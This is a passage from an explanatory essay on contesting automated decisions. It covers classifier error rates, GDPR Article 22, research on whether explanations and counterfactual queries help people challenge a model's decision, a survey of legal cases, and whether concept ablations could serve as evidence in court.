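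An ablation also doesn't show how often the classifier would be wrong about individuals. Suppose it correctly labels 81% of gay men, wrongly labels 19% of straight men as gay, and 7% of men are gay. Among 1,000 men, it would label about 57 gay men and 177 straight men as gay. About three quarters of the men it labels as gay would be straight, even if it relied only on features that its developers consider legitimate.

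### Explanations and the right to contest a decision

In the EU, people can challenge some automated decisions without proving discrimination. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, quoted in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), requires safeguards including the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Researchers disagree about whether explanations of a model help people contest its decisions.

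Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations are usually too weak. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong by the decision maker's own standards. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay makes a normative error if it rejects someone who would have repaid. It makes an epistemic error if its model puts an applicant's probability of repayment below the bank's threshold when the true probability, given her features, is above it.

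Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. The model is probably making a mistake, since larger loans are harder to repay. But it may be wrong only about people who ask for slightly more than she did, and right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations combined with such intuitions reveal an error somewhere among applicants like her, which isn't sufficient reason to reverse the decision in her case.

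They propose three kinds of evidence that are. The first is that equally well-supported models disagree about the person. In the hiring case, the applicant could ask the employer to train ten heads that perform equally well. If six would invite her, her rejection depends on an arbitrary choice of head. The second is that the decision used incorrect information, such as someone else's recording. The third is that it ignored information that would have changed the outcome, such as her success in the same job elsewhere.

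A concept ablation usually falls short of this standard. It shows how the head responds to an edited embedding, so an implausible response may reveal a flaw in the head without showing that the applicant deserved an invitation. But Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision maker's own norms, which discrimination law can override. An employer may not reject a woman because of her sex, even if using sex makes its predictions more accurate. Evidence that the software uses gender can therefore matter legally even if it doesn't show that her score was inaccurate.

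Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income \$5,000 higher. They agree that a single counterfactual is often a poor basis for contesting a decision, partly because it is inefficient at detecting errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose. The hiring applicant could submit the same recording with a different background or without earrings. She would still have to work out which changes to try, and a few queries could miss a cue she hadn't thought of.

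Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right to test modified inputs without access to the model's internals. The argument rests partly on a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025:

| Access to evidence about the system | Resolved cases | Successful challenges |
|---|---|---|
| full | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| none | 11 | 1 (9%) |

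The six failures with full access all concerned online platforms that American law shields from liability, so good evidence didn't help. Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes, since people with strong cases are more likely to bring them and to obtain evidence. The coding may also add to the difference, because Stewart counted access as partial if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who win are likely to have made such claims. One researcher coded all the cases, and 17 of the 28 without access were still unresolved.

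One of Stewart's examples shows that a claimant may not need to look inside a system. In EEOC v. iTutorGroup (2023), the agency obtained a \$365,000 settlement because patterns in the company's decisions showed that its software filtered out older applicants. An ablation requires more access, since the tester needs the embeddings and the head. Input tests and outcome data are easier to obtain and closer to the legal question. An ablation is most useful after those tests or data have revealed a problem and the parties want to know which cue is responsible.

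A brief search found no court or regulator that has weighed a concept ablation. A thorough search of legal databases might find an example, perhaps in an expert's report that never led to a published ruling. Without a precedent, a party that submits an ablation will have to persuade the court that the method is reliable and that its result is right. The best evidence it could offer for the method is the error rates on heads with known reliance.
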